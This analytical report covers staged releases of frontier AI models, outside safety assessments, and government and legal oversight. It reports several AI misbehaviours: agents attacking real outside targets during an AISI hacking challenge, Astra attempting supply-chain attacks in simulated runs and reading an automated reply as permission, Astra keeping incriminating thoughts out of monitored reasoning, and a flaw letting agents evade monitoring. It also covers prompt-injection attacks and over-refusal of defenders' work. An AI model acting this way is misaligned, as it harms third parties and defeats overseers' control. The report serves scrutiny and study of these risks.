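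About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its paid plans. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. At the same time, Google began admitting hundreds more vetted defenders to Fairwind as partners. The cyber version with looser restrictions remained available only through that programme.

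Google used the two weeks to test its protections further, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian report *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* lists assessments of biological misuse, cyber threats and unauthorised actions by agents. It also gives a success rate of 0.7% for prompt-injection attacks in a test with 15 adaptive attempts. Without the figure from 30 September or the pass mark, readers can't tell whether Google widened access because of that result.

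### GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers

OpenAI released Astra first and the more dangerous GPT-6 Cyber two months later. On 5 November, it gave this specialised model to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA reports that OpenAI made the older GPT-5.6 Cyber available to all Daybreak Red customers the same day.

Releasing the newest model to a few people and its predecessor to a larger group gives the larger group useful tools immediately, and lets OpenAI see how its customers behave with a weaker model before it gives them a stronger one. OpenAI can also compare the two groups, although the customers it selected for GPT-6 Cyber probably differ from the rest in skill and resources.

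### What a limited release can and cannot reveal

Real users bring tasks that test authors would not think of. They connect the model to old software, leave it running overnight, give it contradictory instructions and return to the same project for weeks. This use can expose faults that appear only after many steps or when two tools interact. It also tests whether the developer's staff can read alerts, answer complaints and close accounts while ordinary business continues.

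A preview also lets the developer measure how often a failure happens. A red team might find five ways to make an agent delete files, but it can't establish how often the agent would do so in normal work. If partners run 50,000 tasks and the agent deletes the wrong files in ten, the observed rate is one in 5,000. The developer can compare this with the rate forecast in deployment simulation and correct the simulation before the next stage.

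Skilled partners can also reveal the elicitation gap. A security company may have tools that the developer lacks and years of experience in the kind of work the model does badly on its own. If its staff achieve far more with the model than the developer's testers did, the developer underestimated the model's ability and should repeat the capability tests with the partner's methods.

Misuse is much harder to observe in a preview, because vetted users have contracts and reputations to lose and most of them want to do legitimate work. The preview may include none of the attackers who will lie about who they are, split a forbidden job into harmless-looking requests, steal accounts and share jailbreaks.

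Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are strong. A preview with trusted partners has a 98% chance of passing without misuse if the safeguards are strong, and still a 95% chance if they are weak, because hardly any partners attempt misuse. A preview without misuse then raises the probability that the safeguards are strong from 50% to only about 51%.

Suppose the developer also hires 20 attackers, who together have an 80% chance of defeating weak safeguards and a 10% chance of defeating strong ones. If they fail, the probability that the safeguards are strong rises from 50% to about 82%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of incidents among friendly users is such weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. The same preview may still give excellent evidence about accidental damage, because careful users also give a model ambiguous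 instructions.

The hired attackers should use ordinary accounts, and the monitoring staff shouldn't know who they are. Some should try to join the programme with false identities. Others should start with a genuine partner's account, as if they had stolen it. Both approaches test the claim that the people with access are trustworthy, which partners' good behaviour can't test.

A preview cannot permanently settle how risky a model is. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may reassess a model's risk after deployment using monitoring, incident investigations and experience with other models. Developers should therefore keep their conditions for reversing a release in force after the public has access, which is when they will learn most about attackers.

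### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop legitimate security work, jobs with no obvious connection to security, and long-running agents. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In other products, including the API, the task simply stops, so a company that runs the model overnight could lose a day to one false alarm.

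Even an accurate monitor will mostly interrupt innocent people when misuse is rare. Suppose a product handles two million tasks a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly stops one in 1,000 of the others will stop 90 harmful tasks and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so about 96% of its interruptions will be mistakes.

Restrictions hurt defenders most, because their work often looks like an attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the broadly released Astra will review code for security flaws but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that demonstrates a flaw. Defenders use these exploits to show that a flaw is real, persuade a busy maintainer to fix it, and check that the fix works, but a criminal could use the same code to break in.

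The results from GPT-6 Cyber suggest that tight restrictions could prevent a lot of useful work. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. The model also helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

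These figures support arguments both for and against wider access. Defenders without the model may leave flaws unfixed that somebody else will find, but 588 working attacks on unknown flaws would be disastrous if attackers had them. If a small group finds the flaws first and maintainers fix them before wider release, later users will find fewer easy targets. A developer could make this a condition of wider release, for example by requiring fixes for 90% of the serious flaws that the first group reported. It would also have to allow time for people to install the fixes.

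Vetting can delay or exclude legitimate users. A large security company can spare staff to complete an application, while a volunteer who maintains important free software may not have a company. The developer should record how long applications take, whom it turns away and why, and how many appeals against blocked work succeed. If many legitimate users are waiting, it can hire more reviewers before it considers weakening the safeguards.

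### Evidence or a schedule

A developer can widen access because of what it has learned or because its schedule says to. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which, since a company that follows a schedule will usually have test results to publish too. The best clue is whether a result from the current stage could have changed the next step.

| Release decision | What the developer announced in advance | Evidence for the decision |
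|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to paying users | Access "in the coming days" | Tests before launch, with no stated result required from the first organisations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Release in October | Failures in tests of scope and honest reporting |
| GPT-6.2 Astra released | No known date | New tests of a new version, with mixed results |
| Gemini 4 Argon to paid users | The order of access, but no date | Further tests of safeguards during the restricted stage |
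| GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers | Access "over the coming weeks" | No stated condition |

GPT-6 Astra's first external stage mainly followed a schedule. OpenAI had gathered its evidence before launch, and a few days with selected organisations would have been enough to find a broken monitor or many false alarms, but not slow or well-hidden misuse. GPT-5.6 had spent about two weeks with a small group, at the US government's request, but even two weeks is short for finding an attack that might take a month to discover.

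GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of a developer putting evidence ahead of its schedule. OpenAI had a date, products waiting for the model and a developer conference the next day, but it still held the release back. Argon is an intermediate case. Google left the release date open and continued testing, so it could respond to a bad result, but it is unclear what result would have kept it from widening access.

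In August, OpenAI kept its Astra work paused until it had moved each workload to systems that met a new security standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That condition is much better than a fixed-length pause, because waiting a month doesn't by itself make anything safer and staff can check whether a workload has met the condition.

Customers and staff need dates to plan around, so a developer needs some schedule. It can announce the earliest possible date for each stage, along with the conditions that must also be met. It should also decide in advance what happens if the date arrives and nobody has reviewed the evidence. If access widens automatically, anyone with concerns has to stop it in time, perhaps with half the data and a launch event already booked, whereas requiring a signed approval means the people who want the release have to obtain the evidence first.

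## Having outsiders check the decision

The people who sign the approval work for the developer, which chose the risks to test, built the tests, set the pass mark and earns money from the release. Even honest staff share assumptions with the colleagues who built the model, and when a launch is close, they may find it easier to explain away a doubtful score than to investigate it.

Outsiders sometimes find what the developer has missed. In July 2025, specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on its own remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two flaws that could have let an attacker control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the specialists thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. They later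 found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

An outsider isn't always independent, though. An assessor that needs the developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Money can create the same pressure, and some assessors turn down the payment OpenAI offers.

### What an assessor needs

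Like the developer's own testers, an assessor needs the model both with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide what it can do. For Astra, SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards. Developers often keep changing a model after they hand it over, so an assessor should also repeat some tests on the released version.

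Assessors who have too little time usually drop the most realistic tests. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether Astra could hide its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning. When told to reason in a particular way, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests Astra could keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests with agents, so it made no claim about whether monitors would catch Astra in practice.

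Assessors also need internal evidence, such as training records, monitoring logs and the model's original reasoning. That reasoning may contain the only sign that the model failed on purpose. OpenAI normally gives outside users summaries of it, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated hacking runs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers supplied their most capable internal models, the original reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it can cover models that are never released publicly.

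Some tests are too large for an outsider to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results instead of repeating the work. Their advice changed the final training process, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. A review like this can expose a weak method, but the reviewers depend on the developer's data.

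Finally, an assessor needs freedom to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and define anything they learn from an unreleased model as its confidential information. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published their findings. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe a working attack. But if a developer can block a report, readers can't tell whether the published assessments are typical or only the favourable ones. A fairer rule would let the developer remove dangerous details and let the assessor disclose that details were removed and whether they affect the conclusion.

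### The UK institute's tests of Astra

Outside testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

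This and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic inspired the institute's test of whether Astra would attack outside targets during a simulated hacking challenge. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 100 scenarios, in which the model is partway through the challenge and earlier attempts have failed. Another model simulated everything outside the tested model, so no real system was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with Astra's cyber classifiers off.

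Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives Astra's figure as 29.2% and describes these runs as completed attacks, but the institute's category also includes attempts that the simulated maintainer rejected. Other runs ended before Astra could try to deliver the code, so a longer test might have produced a higher rate.

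The figure of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%, in OpenAI's system card comes from an earlier version of the test with a less realistic simulation, so the difference doesn't mean that Astra became more dangerous between the two publications. The higher rate in the more realistic version also doesn't rule out that Astra attacked only because it recognized the simulation, since realism may not be the only thing that changed between the versions.

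Ten of the 100 scenarios were the ones in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, and it attempted delivery in 26 of the 50 runs of those ten. If the 29% covers all 100 scenarios equally, the rate in the other 90 was still about 27%, so including the ten raised the overall rate only slightly.

The researchers then added one sentence to the ten scenarios, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempted deliveries fell to 4 in 49 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The system card reports only 2 in 500 runs after a similar clarification, but those runs were not limited to the ten worst scenarios. A developer can't rely on every customer to write such clear instructions.

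In 82% of runs in the ten scenarios, Astra asked at least once for permission to do something specific. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting that the reply was probably automated. A developer can partly fix this without changing the model, by making the automated reply refuse permission for anything that needs a person's consent.

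Souly and colleagues accept that Astra's suspicions about the simulation may have contributed to its behaviour. But Astra once declared a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters, so its judgement about whether a target is real is a poor safeguard. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. OpenAI's own shortcut test had recorded no violations by Astra, so the institute's work illustrates why a second team should design its own test.

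AISI also tested capability on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At GPT-6 Astra's speed, an assessor with a week could complete only about four runs one after another.

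The institute listed several reasons not to apply the result directly to real companies. The models had no safeguards, no security staff were trying to stop them, and some standard Windows protections were off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report, adds that AISI had expected the network to challenge models for much longer. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but anyone who gets past those protections can still use the underlying capability. OpenAI had found GPT-6.2 easier to jailbreak than GPT-6. The public learned of the result on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 went on sale.

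### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Testing only the public product would probably not have revealed it. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

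OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines terms quoted by thezvi with details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

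| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
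| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

This gives outsiders material they rarely see, including unreleased models, versions saved during training and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo's publishing terms are also better than the pilot's. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

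Critics object mainly to the limits on contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

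These restrictions matter because a worried engineer can point an assessor to a log that nobody has examined, which may not appear in the documents the company chose to write. Employees may hesitate to do so if their employer has to know about the conversation first. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and thezvi expects that to discourage others. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the new terms a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

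Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. It also reports that the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's new assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

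OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Developers also fear that an assessor might pass trade secrets to a rival, which is a good reason for secure devices and confidentiality agreements but a weaker one for letting the company choose whom the assessor interviews.

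None of the four assignments directly covers whether OpenAI follows its own release rules. The closest is Transluce's second study, planned for early 2027, which should include information on how test results influence releases. In mid-November, Boise State Public Radio described Anthropic's programme only as something the company had said it would set up.

### Government limits in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government directly influenced who could use several new models. An executive order created a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* says this review happens before public release, while TechCentral says it happens before release even to trusted partners. Under the first description, partners could already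 be using the model during the review. Officials had not finished the framework by late June.

The government used a stronger power against Anthropic on 12 June, when it issued an export control order requiring the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, only days after their release. Two weeks later, officials let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, before they allowed Fable 5 to return. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so restoring it first makes sense only if officials relied more on knowing the users than on the product's safeguards.

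On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 approved customers before release. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but conceded that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. Altman supported extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

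Officials argue that early access lets them find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model is widely available. They don't profit from the release, and they may have classified information that companies can't use in their tests. A 30-day review is long enough for many automated tests and some expert work, but not for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025.

OpenAI warned that the arrangement could keep useful tools from security professionals, businesses and international partners. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed that the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

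His criticism deserves weight, but it isn't conclusive. Amazon has a financial interest in Anthropic, and officials may have had evidence that Stamos couldn't see. Even if Fable was no worse than its rivals, they may all have been unsafe. Still, a government that restricts a release should meet the standard expected of a developer. It should state the threshold, describe as much of the evidence as it safely can, and say what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

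Restrictions could also make developers less candid. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, traced officials' alarm to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. Developers who expect an honest warning to lead to a shutdown have a reason to publish fewer warnings.

### Legal duties to test and audit

Most outside assessment still depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's work with the US and British government testers began with voluntary agreements. OpenAI links its four new agreements to the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies voluntarily accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

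The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

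The Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator. But developers that sign the EU's code of practice, which can help them show that they comply with the Act, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models. There are two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a common excuse while few organisations can do the work.

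California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and relies on disclosure. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much they were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires an independent audit, so a developer could comply by disclosing that no outsider had tested its model.

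Authorities can also act after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no assessor was allowed to see, but usually long after the release. The European Commission has more direct power over release scope, since the AI Act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
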